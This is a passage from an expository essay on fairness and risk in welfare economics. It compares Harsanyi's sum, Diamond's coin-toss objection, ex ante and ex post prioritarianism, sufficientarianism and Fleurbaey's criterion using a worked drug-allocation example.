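Borah (2019), in *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer*, goes further. He imagines a patient, Tom, who would rather have a 90% chance of a kidney, leaving 10% to another patient, than be certain of getting it. In experiments, some people do give away part of their chance of a prize. But on this approach the coin toss's value depends on the patients' attitudes. If neither Ann nor Bob cares about fair procedures, the sum is again the same with or without the coin toss. Diamond's argument did not depend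 on Bob wanting fairness for its own sake.

### The loser asks for a second toss

Suppose the system tosses the coin and it lands heads, so the drug should go to Ann. Bob points out that the hospital preferred tossing a coin to giving the drug to Ann, and that it faces those two options again. By its own standards it should toss once more. If he loses again he can repeat the argument, and Ann will never get the drug.

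*Consistent updating of social welfare functions* (Hayashi, 2011) reproduces the best-known version of this problem, by the economist Mark Machina. A mother has a single treat for her daughter Abigail or her son Benjamin, and would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either child. Before the toss, Benjamin gets her to put this preference in writing and sign it. When he loses, he shows her the statement and demands another toss, but she replies, "You had your chance!"

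Machina thinks Benjamin's mother is right. Benjamin assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, a principle decision theorists call consequentialism, although the word means something else in ethics. His mother rejects this principle because the chance he had before the toss still matters to her. Hayashi reports Hammond's proof that an evaluator who respects ex ante Pareto, follows through on plans and looks only at what can still happen must maximize a weighted sum of expected utilities. That rules out Diamond's preference, so the mother, who shares it, must reject at least one of these three conditions.

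Bradley and Stefánsson explain why the earlier chance matters. If Bob gets a second toss whenever he loses the first, he wins with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾, and Ann's chance falls to ¼. The second toss would therefore be unfair to Ann, even though it looks exactly like the first.

Epstein and Segal's approach gives the same answer and shows how the evaluator's priorities change after the toss. Suppose the coin has landed heads, and let x and y be the utilities that Ann and Bob can now expect. Before the toss, Ann's expected utility was half of x, since tails would give her nothing, while Bob's was half of y plus 2 from the tails side. Putting ½x and ½y + 2 into the formula for W gives

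W = 2 + ¾x + ½y + xy/16

This function is still quadratic, but it now gives Ann more weight than Bob because he has already had a chance that she didn't share. Giving her the drug scores 5, and tossing again scores 4.75.

Hayashi is not satisfied with a judge who simply carries out an earlier plan, and calls such a judge a "slave" of the past. If fairness was a reason for the plan, there should also be a reason to follow it now. Hayashi requires a judgment made after the toss to meet the same ethical conditions as the one made before it, though the weights given to different people may depend on what could have happened but didn't.

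Such a reason is harder to find when tossing the coin means giving up some benefit. Suppose the hospital chooses B over improved A, and the coin lands tails. If the hospital can still give Ann 4.2 instead of giving Bob 4, a judge who looks only at what can still happen will choose Ann. But then Bob never had a real chance, and a judge who foresees this has no reason to toss the coin.

Bradley and Stefánsson reply, for their three-person version, that having a chance is itself a benefit, and that ignoring the result of the toss would take that benefit away. The judge therefore has a reason to honour the toss afterwards, and can predict this beforehand. They also mention another explanation, that whoever wins the toss then has a right to the good. Both explanations fit the way people ordinarily treat a lottery, where the organizer is not free to overrule the draw.

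The judge must also decide which patient gets heads before learning how the coin landed, so someone who values fair chances will sometimes have good reason to avoid information. Critics treat this behaviour as a sign of irrationality. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that this type of criticism fails against people who value prospects in their own right, not just as a means to good outcomes. For example, a person who wanted Bob to have a fair chance, and gave up a little for it, got something they wanted.

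### Why standard models of fairness can't express the preference

Economists have several formulas for people who care about fairness as well as their own income, and most of these formulas apply to final payoffs. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, examined five leading ones and asked what happens when the payoffs are uncertain. One is by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If I get m and you get y, my utility is

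U(m, y) = m − α × max(y − m, 0) − β × max(m − y, 0)

The number α measures how much I dislike being behind you, and β how much I dislike being ahead.

Suppose I slightly prefer 8 for me and 5 for you to an equal split of 7 each. Now suppose we toss a coin. On heads I get 1,000 and you get nothing, and on tails we get whichever of the two splits I choose. Since heads already favours me so heavily, I might prefer the equal split on tails. Fudenberg and Levine call a pattern like this ex ante fairness.

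If we take expected values of U, the formula can't make my choice on tails depend on how unfair heads is to you. With α = ½ and β = ¼, the split of 8 and 5 is worth 7.25 to me, the equal split is worth 7, and heads is worth 750. Heads adds 375 to both options, so the whole gamble is worth 378.625 with the unequal split on tails and 378.5 with the equal one, and I still choose the unequal split. The argument uses only independence, so it applies to all five models, and to a reward model that scores finished outcomes before a system averages the scores.

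We could instead put expected payoffs into the formula. Fudenberg and Levine show that this allows a concern for ex ante fairness but not for ex post fairness, which they define as sometimes preferring a gamble in which both people win or both lose to one in which exactly one wins. Prospects C and B differ in this way, but both give Ann and Bob an expected payoff of 2 each, so a formula that uses only expected payoffs must rank them equally.

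A mixture of the two calculations can express both concerns, but then I no longer have a fixed ranking of gambles over my own income. Suppose you win a prize if a coin lands tails, and I would rather win on tails too, so that we share a fate. If my ranking of my own gambles ignored your results, I would still want to win on tails after your prize moved to heads. But then I would prefer opposite fates, which contradicts my first preference because the two sides of a fair coin are interchangeable. Fudenberg and Levine use this argument to prove that nobody with consistent preferences can both care about ex post fairness and rank their own gambles without regard to how other people's results correlate with theirs.

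### If a chance is itself worth having

Bradley and Stefánsson ask what Diamond's objection, if he is right, implies about the value of a risky prospect for the person who faces it. They keep ex ante Pareto and drop statewise dominance.

Their answer compares a gamble's certainty equivalent with an unequal distribution's equally distributed equivalent. The first is the sure amount that is exactly as good for the person taking the gamble. The second is the amount that would be exactly as good overall if everyone had it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob gets $100, and each finds the gamble as good as a sure $50. A judge who dislikes inequality thinks that $100 for one and nothing for the other is only as good as $40 each. By ex ante Pareto, the toss is as good as $50 each, so it is better than giving the money to either of them outright. But if Ann and Bob dislike gambling so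 much that the toss is worth only $30 to each, giving the money to one of them outright is better. When both have the same attitude to risk, the toss is better exactly when the judge is more averse to inequality than Ann and Bob are to risk.

Buchak offers an alternative to expected utility as a theory of how people should value risks. In her theory, a cautious person gives a chance of improvement less weight than its probability. Suppose Ann and Bob each square the probability, so that a half chance counts as a quarter. The coin toss for the drug is then worth 1 to each of them, or 2 in total, compared with 4 for giving it to Ann. A judge who maximizes the total would avoid the coin toss because of the risk it imposes, and only a strong aversion to inequality could reverse this. Bradley and Stefánsson think it would be a coincidence if judges were always averse enough to inequality.

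They prefer a theory in which chances are goods in their own right, with diminishing marginal value like most other goods. Going from no chance to a half chance is then worth more than going from a half chance to certainty. If a half chance of the drug is worth 2.5 to each patient, the coin toss is worth 5 in total, so a judge who adds up what the prospects are worth to people will choose it over both A and improved A.

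This departs further from Harsanyi than Diamond did. We constructed Ann's utility scale so that an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 2 to her. Saying it is worth 2.5 means rejecting expected utility for individuals as well as for the evaluator.

Bradley and Stefánsson draw their evidence from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red, with a known chance of one third, than on black, whose chance could be anything from zero to two thirds. This preference makes sense if each increase in the chance of winning is worth less than the one before, because raising the chance above one third then adds less value than lowering it by the same amount removes.

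But a preference about bets doesn't show that Bob benefits from a fair toss that he loses. Bradley and Stefánsson maintain that a chance is good for people whether or not they want it, but someone who cares only about the patients' health will find that hard to accept.

Bradley and Stefánsson's view also implies that a fair coin isn't always best. Suppose a chance p of the drug is worth 4√p to Ann and 4p to Bob. A fair toss is worth about 4.83 in total, but giving Ann a 1/4 chance and Bob a 3/4 chance is worth 5. They accept that a judge who cares only about the total may have to use a biased coin. They still recommend equal chances as a general practice, because a judge rarely knows how much a chance is worth to each person, and because adjusting the odds to people's attitudes to risk would reward them for becoming less cautious.

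## Giving priority to the worse off, before or after chance is resolved

Diamond wanted Harsanyi's sum to take account of people's chances. Other critics object to how the sum values benefits. In a 1991 lecture, the philosopher Derek Parfit described the priority view, or prioritarianism, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. A prioritarian might help a very sick patient instead of giving a slightly larger benefit to a nearly healthy one, because the sick patient is badly off. An egalitarian, by contrast, would say that the gap between the two patients is bad in itself.

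Prioritarians usually model priority for the worse off by applying a function φ to each person's utility before adding up the results. The function always rises, so more utility is always better, but it is strictly concave, so each further unit adds less value than the one before. If φ is the square root, for example, raising someone from 0 to 1 adds as much value as raising someone from 1 to 4.

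When results are uncertain, we can apply φ to each person's expected utility, or to each person's utility in every possible outcome. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, describes these as the two standard versions of the view:

- ex ante prioritarian value = φ(E[u_Ann]) + φ(E[u_Bob])
- ex post prioritarian value = E[φ(u_Ann) + φ(u_Bob)]

With the square root as φ, the four ways of using the drug score as follows.

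| Prospect | Utilitarian total | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: whole course to Ann | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B: coin toss for the whole course | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| C: untried method, works for both or neither | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| D: usual division, 1.5 each | 3 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

D has the lowest utilitarian total because it does the least good on average. The ex ante rule ranks B and C highest because each patient expects 2, for a score of √2 + √2 = 2.83. D also gives the patients equal expectations, but lower ones, and A comes last because Bob expects nothing. The ex ante rule therefore ranks tossing a coin above giving the drug to Ann, as Diamond does.

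The ex post rule ranks D first and A, B and C equally. Each option has four numbers, one for each patient on each side of the coin, and its score is the sum of half the square root of each number. A, B and C all have two 4s and two 0s, and the order doesn't affect the sum, so they get the same score.

*Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* explains that both utilitarianism and prioritarianism need comparable differences in well-being, but the square root also needs a meaningful zero. If we add 10 to every utility in the example, C's ex post score becomes 6.90 and D's becomes 6.78, which reverses the ranking. That makes sense if both patients are so well off that going without the drug would not be a disaster, but not if we have only relabelled the scale. Prioritarians therefore take the numbers to measure well-being, and many also accept that a prospect is better for someone when it gives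 them a higher expected well-being.

### Overruling everyone affected

Ann and Bob each expect 2 from C and 1.5 from D. Ex ante Pareto therefore ranks C above D, but the ex post rule ranks D above C, by 2.45 to 2. Inequality can't explain this disagreement, because both prospects leave the patients equal however the coin lands.

The conflict can arise with only one person. If only Ann were affected, a sure 1.5 would score 1.22 and an even chance of 4 or 0 would score 1. The ex post rule treats that gamble as no better than a sure 1, although for Ann it is as good as a sure 2. Gustafsson shows that every strictly concave φ leads to cases like this. Such a function always gives some loss more weight than a slightly larger gain, so a gamble between the two can be good for Ann and still score badly.

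Other rules that favour equality face a similar problem. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, prove that every continuous rule of this kind, if applied ex post, sometimes conflicts with ex ante Pareto. Their argument applies to B, where each patient expects 2 from the coin toss, but an ex post judge who dislikes inequality would prefer to give each of them 2 for certain. The judge would still prefer this if the certain amount were very slightly less than 2, even though both patients would then expect more from the toss. Insuring or compensating the loser might not remove the conflict, unless utility can move freely between people and between possible outcomes.

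An egalitarian can at least say that the judge gains equality in the final outcome by rejecting B. Someone who rejects C in favour of D needs a different justification.

### Defending the ex post rule

In *Prioritarianism for prospects*, Rabinowicz (2002) rejects the assumption that whatever is better for everyone must be better overall. He holds that the extra weight on benefits to the worse off is part of moral evaluation, not prudence. When Ann thinks only of her own interests, she has no reason to give extra weight to the outcomes in which she does badly, but a moral judge does. C can therefore be better for both patients and worse overall. This makes prioritarianism consistent, but it allows a judge to reject a gamble that is good for Ann even when nobody else is involved.

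Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve based an objection on this in 2009. As Porter (2012) summarizes it, they argued that prioritarianism gives the wrong answer for a single person alone, and then fails to adjust appropriately when several people are involved. Under the square root, the sure 1.5 scores 1.22 for Ann alone, and the gamble scores 1. If the choice is instead between 1.5 each for Ann and Bob and the whole course for Ann, the average scores per person are again 1.22 and 1. Yet Ann's possible loss in the gamble comes with a possible gain for her, whereas Bob gets nothing in return when the drug goes to Ann.

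Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, replies that we may reasonably be more cautious for others than they would be for themselves. People who gamble for themselves and lose can take responsibility for the result, but good people find it harder to get over losing a gamble they took on someone else's behalf. Bovens claims only that this makes extra caution permissible, whereas the ex post rule requires it. The argument also depends on how human decision-makers feel about bad outcomes, so it gives a hospital less reason to write the same caution into software.

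Adler and Sanchirico defend the ex post approach by criticizing the ex ante approach. People who judge ex ante use expected utility to value each person's prospect, so they accept something like the independence axiom for individuals, but they abandon it when ranking prospects for the group. They can't defend this just by saying that independence is too demanding, because that would also count against their use of expected utility for individuals. They have to explain why the axiom applies to individuals but not to society, and Diamond's appeal to fair chances is one attempt to do so.

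### Ord's counterexample

In 2015, Toby Ord described a case that looks worse for the ex post rule than C and D do. *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie, 2023) presents it with these numbers, again using the square root.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gamble | 4 each | 100 each | 52 each | 12 |
| Unequal certainty | 36 and 49 | 36 and 49 | 36 and 49 | 13 |

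The ex post rule picks the unequal certainty, although both people expect less from it and it is unequal however the coin lands, while the shared gamble is equal in expectation and in every outcome. Ord concluded that following a view with egalitarian appeal can increase inequality while making everyone's prospects worse. A similar case exists for any strictly concave φ.

This happens because φ gives more weight both to people who are badly off compared with others and to outcomes in which everyone is badly off. The gap between 36 and 49 lowers an option's value only slightly, but the half chance of leaving both people at 4 lowers it a great deal.

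Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug replied in 2019 that prioritarians give inequality no weight of its own, so Ord's case should trouble them no more than any other violation of ex ante Pareto. Alexandrie thinks this reply proves too much. Utilitarians prefer giving one person slightly more than 2 and another nothing to giving them 1 each, and they can't dismiss objections to that preference just by saying that they give distribution no weight. Ord also observed that many prioritarians started out wanting more equal distributions and adopted the view to explain that preference. Adler and Holtug are right, though, that the case involves no new mechanism. The same risk aversion that makes the rule rank D above C also makes it rank the unequal certainty higher here.

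Alexandrie argues that prioritarians can avoid Ord's result and keep expected utility by adopting an alternative from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, which averages the equally distributed equivalents of the outcomes. But they must then give up some other principles that many of them find attractive, including one about the difference between B and C.

### Two good choices that add up to a worse prospect

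The ex ante rule always satisfies ex ante Pareto in a single choice, but Gustafsson argues that this apparent advantage disappears when a judge makes a series of choices.

His example can be adapted to the hospital. Suppose the system tosses a coin before deciding what to do with the drug. It can then divide the course in the usual way or give all of it to one patient, Ann after heads and Bob after tails. Nothing is uncertain once the coin has landed, so the two prioritarian rules agree. Giving the whole course to one patient scores 2, and dividing it scores 2.45. The system therefore divides the drug whichever way the coin landed, and each patient gets 1.5 for certain.

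But the system could have followed another plan, prospect B, which gives the whole course to Ann on heads and to Bob on tails. Each patient expects 2 from B, so by following the ex ante rule at every step, the system leaves both with lower expectations than they could have had. Before the toss, B scores higher than D even under the ex ante rule, by 2.83 to 2.45. Gustafsson proves that this problem arises for every strictly concave φ, as long as the judge treats each choice as the start of the whole problem.

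Someone might object that the better plan was never available, because the system would have abandoned it after the toss. Gustafsson answers that the system would have abandoned it only because of the ex ante rule, which is the rule we are trying to assess.

A more promising reply is to pick the best plan at the start and stick to it, as the mother in Machina's example did when she refused her son a second coin toss. This "resolute" version of the ex ante rule produces B, but it has two difficulties.

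This approach needs a starting point for calculating everyone's expectations. If the starting point is each decision-maker's first choice, the problem can return. One doctor might face her first choice after the coin lands heads and another after it lands tails, and both would divide the drug. The beginning of time would give everyone a common starting point, but many people might never have existed, and it is doubtful that they had an expected level of well-being at that moment.

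Resoluteness also conflicts with the idea behind prioritarianism. After heads, the resolute judge must give Ann 4 and Bob nothing, knowing that they could have had 1.5 each. Machina's mother had only one treat, so honouring the toss didn't mean turning down an equal division, as it does for the hospital. A prioritarian who refuses the equal division knowingly favours the person who will be better off, when no uncertainty remains.

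The ex post rule avoids this problem. It ranks D above B before the toss and divides the drug afterwards, so its ranking doesn't change, although both patients would have expected more from B. Gustafsson sees no good reason to accept ex ante Pareto for single choices but reject it for plans, and concludes that the usual argument for the ex ante rule fails. He adds that the sequential conflict may be more awkward for ex ante judges, because ex post judges don't claim to be guided by people's expectations.

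### When only the link between people's fates changes

B and C give each patient the same chances, but in B exactly one patient succeeds, while in C the patients succeed or fail together. The economist Roger Myerson introduced an example like this in 1981, and Broome and others have since used it to distinguish egalitarianism from prioritarianism.

An egalitarian who looks at final outcomes prefers C, where the patients always end up equal. Both prioritarian rules rank B and C equally, because they evaluate each person's prospect without comparing it with anyone else's. An egalitarian who looks only at expectations also ranks them equally.

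In 2017, the philosopher David McCarthy made indifference in such cases part of his definition of prioritarianism. Alexandrie is not convinced, since Parfit's lecture did not mention risk. He also cites Fleurbaey's point that C includes a chance that nobody ends up badly off. Someone could value that chance without caring how people compare with one another.

Bovens separates four concerns that a judge might have about a risky prospect. In his version of the cases, the equal division has the same expected total as the others, so it gives each patient 2 for certain instead of 1.5.

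| Prospect | Patients equal in every outcome | No risk to either patient | Same total in every outcome | Equal expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2 each for certain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who cares only about inequality in final outcomes prefers C to B, while someone who fears that the whole group will do badly prefers B. The ex post prioritarian rule scores both A and C at 2, compared with 2.83 when each person gets 2 for certain. It therefore penalizes A's inequality, which involves no risk, as much as C's risk, which involves no inequality.

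### Conditions that lead to the ex post rule

Harsanyi derived his sum from a few general premises. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, do the same for the ex post prioritarian rule. They consider a fixed group of at least three people and a given set of probabilities, and prove that a complete and transitive ranking of prospects follows the rule exactly when it meets five conditions:

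- Pareto without risk: if two prospects are both certain, the one that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better.
- The Pigou–Dalton principle without risk: a certain transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, if it doesn't reverse their positions.
- Continuity: very small changes in people's utilities don't make the ranking jump.
- Social expected utility: the value of a prospect is the probability-weighted average of a score for each outcome.
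- Independence of the unconcerned: if a choice doesn't change what someone gets in any possible outcome, that person's utilities have no effect on the ranking.

Adler and colleagues defend the independence condition using the example of people who are already dead. If archaeologists discovered that Cleopatra had lived a miserable life, that should not change today's policies. A planner who doesn't know how well her life went should also be able to ignore it, so the condition has to cover people whose well-being is uncertain.

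The ex ante prioritarian rule meets every condition except social expected utility. If independence has to hold only when there is no risk, many more rules qualify, including Fleurbaey's alternative. The choice between that alternative and the ex post rule therefore depends largely on whether to extend independence to risky prospects.

Ex ante Pareto is not on the list, and restoring even a small part of it causes trouble. Suppose we require only that two prospects be equally good when everyone faces the same risk and their expectations are the same. Suppose we also say that dividing each outcome's total equally is always an improvement. Adler and colleagues prove that no ranking can combine these two principles with independence of the unconcerned. Ann and Bob are enough to show why:

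1. C, in which both patients win on heads, is as good as a certain 2 each. So is a reversed version of C in which both win on tails.
2. A certain 2 each is better than B, because it divides the same totals equally. C and its reversed version are therefore both better than any prospect in which exactly one patient wins.
3. In C and B, Ann wins on heads. The two prospects differ only in whether Bob wins on heads or tails. Since C is better, it is better for Bob to win on heads.
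4. By independence, this must also be true if Ann wins on tails. But then exactly one patient winning is better than both winning on tails, which contradicts step 2.

Anyone who judges ex post, keeps independence and wants more equal outcomes must therefore sometimes set aside people's expectations, even when everyone faces the same risk. Adler and colleagues reply that their rule still respects individuals in another way. Moving Bob's win from heads to tails changes nobody's chances, and their rule, unlike Fleurbaey's alternative, treats the move as neutral.

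### Making sure that everyone has enough

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worse off, but enough small benefits to other people can still outweigh a serious loss. If we take the square root of each person's well-being and add up the results, raising 21 people from 100 to 101 outweighs reducing one person from 1 to 0. Harry Frankfurt and Roger Crisp instead defended sufficientarianism, which mainly aims for everyone to have enough. This requires a threshold for "enough", and critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. Adler and colleagues compare the threshold to a poverty line.

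Their ex post version measures how far each person falls below the threshold in each possible outcome, after applying a function like φ, and then averages the total shortfall across outcomes, weighted by probability. The prospect with the smaller expected shortfall is better, and benefits above the threshold, however large, only break ties.

Ex post sufficientarianism can require extreme caution. Suppose the threshold is a utility of 1, and one option gives everyone 1 for certain. The alternative gives everyone a 99.9% chance of 4 and a 0.1% chance of 0.9. Ex post sufficientarianism ranks the certain option higher, although the alternative gives everyone an expected utility of almost 4. The ex post prioritarian rule ranks the alternative higher, with a score of about 2 per person against 1. Adler and colleagues prove that any ranking which gives absolute priority to final utilities below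 the threshold will sometimes reject an option that has higher expected utility for everyone, even when everyone faces the same risk.

They also prove that no ranking can combine this absolute priority with Pareto without risk and social expected utility. A single scale of scores would have to fit every possible gain above the threshold between any two levels below it, which is impossible with real numbers. An AI system that maximizes the average of one score per outcome therefore can't implement the view in full.

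Two simpler versions fit such a system, but they give no weight to some benefits. One counts the expected number of people who have enough, and the other counts only the expected shortfall. Adler and colleagues compare them using a threshold of 10. Suppose two people both get 0 or both get 30, with equal probability. Raising the 0 to 5 reduces the shortfall but doesn't change the headcount, because neither person reaches 10 in that outcome. Raising the 30 to 35 changes neither measure, so a system using either one would have no reason to provide that benefit, even if doing so required no sacrifice.

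## Criteria that try to respect both points of judgment

The ex post prioritarian rule can reject an option that everyone affected prefers, even when everyone is sure to end up equally well off, and the ex ante rule can violate statewise dominance. The alternative that Alexandrie recommended to prioritarians, averaging equally distributed equivalents, avoids both problems. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) derives it from three short conditions. Its main drawback is that the ranking of two prospects can depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect.

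### Averaging equal levels

Fleurbaey's criterion replaces each possible outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, the equal utility level that would be exactly as good, then averages these levels by probability. With the square root as φ, the level for Ann and Bob is

e(u_Ann, u_Bob) = ((√u_Ann + √u_Bob)/2)²

If Ann has 4 and Bob has 0, the square roots are 2 and 0. Their average is 1, and squaring it gives 1, so this outcome is only as good as one in which Ann and Bob each have 1.

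| Prospect | Equal level, heads | Equal level, tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: whole course to Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: coin toss for the whole course | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: untried method, works for both or neither | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| D: usual division, 1.5 each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

None of the earlier rules produced this ranking:

| Rule | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | A, B and C tied, then D |
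| Ex ante prioritarian | B and C tied, then D, then A |
| Ex post prioritarian | D, then A, B and C tied |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | C, then D, then A and B tied |

C ranks above D here, as it does under the ex ante rule. When the patients always have the same outcome, the equal level is the utility each of them gets, so its average is each patient's expected utility. A and B tie, as they do under the ex post rule.

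Unlike the ex post prioritarian rule, this rule squares each outcome's score, turning it back into a utility level before the judge averages. The curve then penalizes inequality but not risk. In Ord's case, the gamble that gives both people 4 or both people 100 now scores 52, while the certain outcome of 36 and 49 scores 42.25, so the gamble, which both people prefer, ranks higher.

### Three conditions and a short proof

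Fleurbaey's theorem assumes a complete and transitive ranking of prospects that meets three conditions:

- **Statewise dominance.** If one prospect's outcome is at least as good as another's however chance falls, the prospect is at least as good.
- **Pareto for equal risk.** If two prospects both leave everyone equal in every possible outcome, the one with higher expected utility for everyone is better.
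- **Pareto for no risk.** If two prospects are both certain, the one that gives everyone more utility is better.

Prospects B and C show how the proof works, if we also assume that small changes in utility never make the ranking jump.

1. Take the outcome in which Ann has 4 and Bob has 0. By Pareto for no risk, 5 each is better than this and −1 each is worse. Somewhere in between is an equal level that is exactly as good. There can be only one, because a higher equal level always beats a lower one. With the square root as φ, it is 1.
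2. Replace both outcomes of B with 1 each. Each replacement is as good as the original, so by statewise dominance the new prospect is as good as B. C needs no replacement.
3. Both prospects now leave the patients equal in every outcome. Each patient expects 1 from the first and 2 from C, so C is better by Pareto for equal risk.
4. C is therefore better than B.

The same steps work for any pair of prospects. The evaluator doesn't have to accept independence, because the averaging comes from Pareto for equal risk, which follows each person's own expected utility.

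The theorem doesn't determine how much inequality matters. A utilitarian, who takes e to be average utility, satisfies all three conditions. A judge could instead weight people by rank, with ¾ of the weight on whoever is worse off and ¼ on whoever is better off. For two people, this is the same as multiplying the average by one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. An outcome of 4 and 0 again comes to 1, so A to D keep the scores above.

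### Testing the conditions

Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an adviser who shares the judge's values and already knows how the uncertainty will resolve. If one prospect has the better outcome in every possible case, the judge knows that this adviser would recommend it.

In his example against ex ante egalitarianism, climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and harm the low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution will be much worse than it would have been without climate change. But nobody's expected utility falls, since everyone may gain or lose. An ex ante egalitarian therefore considers climate change harmless, despite knowing that the result will be terrible.

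Diamond's supporters could reply that an equal chance of winning has some value. Fleurbaey sets this objection aside by assuming, as Broome proposed, that the utilities already include anything that matters about how an outcome came about. Readers who reject that assumption can still apply the theorem to prospects that are equally fair.

A different objection to Pareto for equal risk is that it ranks C above D even though C carries an even chance that neither patient recovers, and many people would try harder to avoid a disaster that strikes everyone. Fleurbaey suspects that this intuition comes from worrying that a catastrophe in one generation would endanger the next. But the theorem's population is meant to include future people, so their losses already count.

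He also cites the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who observed that avoiding catastrophes means concentrating risk on particular people. If Ann and Bob each have a separate even chance of recovery, there is a ¼ chance that neither recovers. A planner could eliminate that chance by choosing A, which makes Bob the certain loser. Fleurbaey's criterion instead favors C. It assigns 1 to a prospect in which exactly one patient recovers, 1.5 to the separate chances and 2 to C, although the expected number of recoveries is the same in all three. Fleurbaey concedes that preferring the all-or-nothing risk to separate ones is less intuitive. His reply won't persuade someone who thinks that losing a whole community is worse than the sum of what its members lose.

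Like other ex post rules that favour equality, the criterion still violates the full version of ex ante Pareto, because the judge would rather give both patients 1.9 than choose B. Fleurbaey answers that an impartial judge already knows everything relevant about B, since one patient will get 4 and the other nothing, and it doesn't matter which. The patients agree on the toss only because neither knows who will lose. Once the coin had landed, the loser would prefer 1.9, and Fleurbaey gives priority to that fully informed preference. With C, the judge knows no more than the patients do, and so defers to them.

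This defence would allow a planner to set aside people's expectations in many ordinary public decisions, because the planner can usually predict the final distribution quite accurately when a large population faces independent risks.

### When unaffected people change the ranking

Suppose Ann can choose between a certain utility of 2 and a gamble with equal chances of 5 and 0. Her choice doesn't affect Bob's utility. She prefers the gamble because its expected utility is 2.5. If φ is the square root, whether the judge also prefers the gamble depends on Bob's utility level.

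| Bob's utility | Score if Ann takes the sure 2 | Score if Ann gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 32.57 | 31.22 |

The judge approves of the gamble if Bob has nothing and disapproves if he has 2 or 100. The same would be true if Bob had died centuries ago. Fleurbaey's information argument doesn't help here, because the judge learns almost nothing about what will happen to Ann from knowing Bob's fixed utility.

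An obvious repair is to add an exception for cases where some people all face the same risk and everyone else is unaffected and faces no risk. In those cases, the judge should follow the expectations of the people at risk. Fleurbaey shows that this exception cannot be combined with both dominance and any dislike of inequality.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gambles | Ann 4.05, Bob 2 | Ann 0.05, Bob 2 |
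| No risk | Ann 2, Bob 2 | Ann 2, Bob 2 |
| Shared gamble | Ann 2.95, Bob 2.95 | Ann 0.95, Bob 0.95 |

Ann expects 2.05 from her gamble, so by the exception it is better than no risk. No risk is better than the shared gamble, from which each patient expects 1.95, so Ann's gamble must be better than the shared one. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, the shared gamble gives an equal distribution with a slightly smaller total, which a judge who uses the square root prefers. By dominance, the shared gamble should then be at least as good as Ann's, which is a contradiction. If a judge dislikes inequality less, differences smaller than 0.05 produce the same contradiction.

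Fleurbaey proves that any criterion satisfying both dominance and the exception must be a weighted sum of expected utilities. Harsanyi reached the same conclusion, but he assumed independence and a much stronger Pareto principle. Fleurbaey calls his own result a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general.

The most persuasive of Fleurbaey's partial answers is that it can make sense to care about inequality with past generations. If the judge weights people by rank, Bob's level matters only when Ann's gamble could change who is ahead. With Bob at 0 or 100, the judge agrees with Ann that the gamble is better. With Bob at 2, the judge rejects the gamble, which scores 1.63 against 2 for not gambling, because losing would put Ann below him. A generation that is sure to live better than its ancestors could then take any risk, while one that might fall below them would have to be careful.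 He compares this to familiar principles of sustainability. This answer doesn't justify the square-root version, which ranks Ann's gamble as worse even when Bob has 100 and she could never catch up with him.

Another possibility is to leave past generations out of the calculation. The evaluation would then depend on when someone made it, which Fleurbaey considers a deep failure of rationality. But he expects few practical conflicts, since nearly every decision also affects people alive at the time.

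### Weighted mixtures

Fleurbaey's criterion can't rank B above A unless the utilities themselves register the fair chance. Many people find it natural to rank C first, then B, then A, but neither a purely ex ante nor a purely ex post egalitarian can separate all three. Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, considered measures that average the two approaches:

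value = α × W(E[u_Ann], E[u_Bob]) + (1 − α) × E[W(u_Ann, u_Bob)]

Here W is a rule based on the Gini index, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the ex ante part. With the rank weights above and α = ½, C scores 2, B and D score 1.5, and A scores 1.

In *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, Gajdos and Maurin (2004) gave a more general argument for compromise. Their central condition is that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as good in every possible outcome and for every individual, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. With some added conditions on how the ranking responds to higher incomes and to rescaling, they prove that a prospect's overall value lies strictly between its ex ante and ex post values whenever the two differ. The weights on these two values can vary from one prospect to another unless further conditions fix them.

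Gajdos and Maurin illustrate the conflict with trade policy. Without trade, wages are $1,000 a month in both of a country's sectors. With trade, wages stay at $1,000 in one sector, while the other pays $1,500 after a good demand shock or $600 after a bad one. If the shocks are equally likely, the rank weights give trade an ex ante value of $1,012.50 and an ex post value of $912.50, compared with $1,000 for no trade. A mixture favours trade only if α is above ⅞.

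*Social Preferences under Risk* (Saito, 2013) builds a similar compromise into Fehr and Schmidt's model of people's dislike of being ahead or behind. A single parameter sets how much equal expected payoffs matter relative to equal final payoffs. In Saito's opening example, a football fan finds one Super Bowl ticket and wonders whether to tell his equally keen brother. Tossing a coin for it would give them equal chances, but the loser would still envy the winner. *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations* (Chew and Sagi, 2012) instead adds a term for how closely people's results move together.

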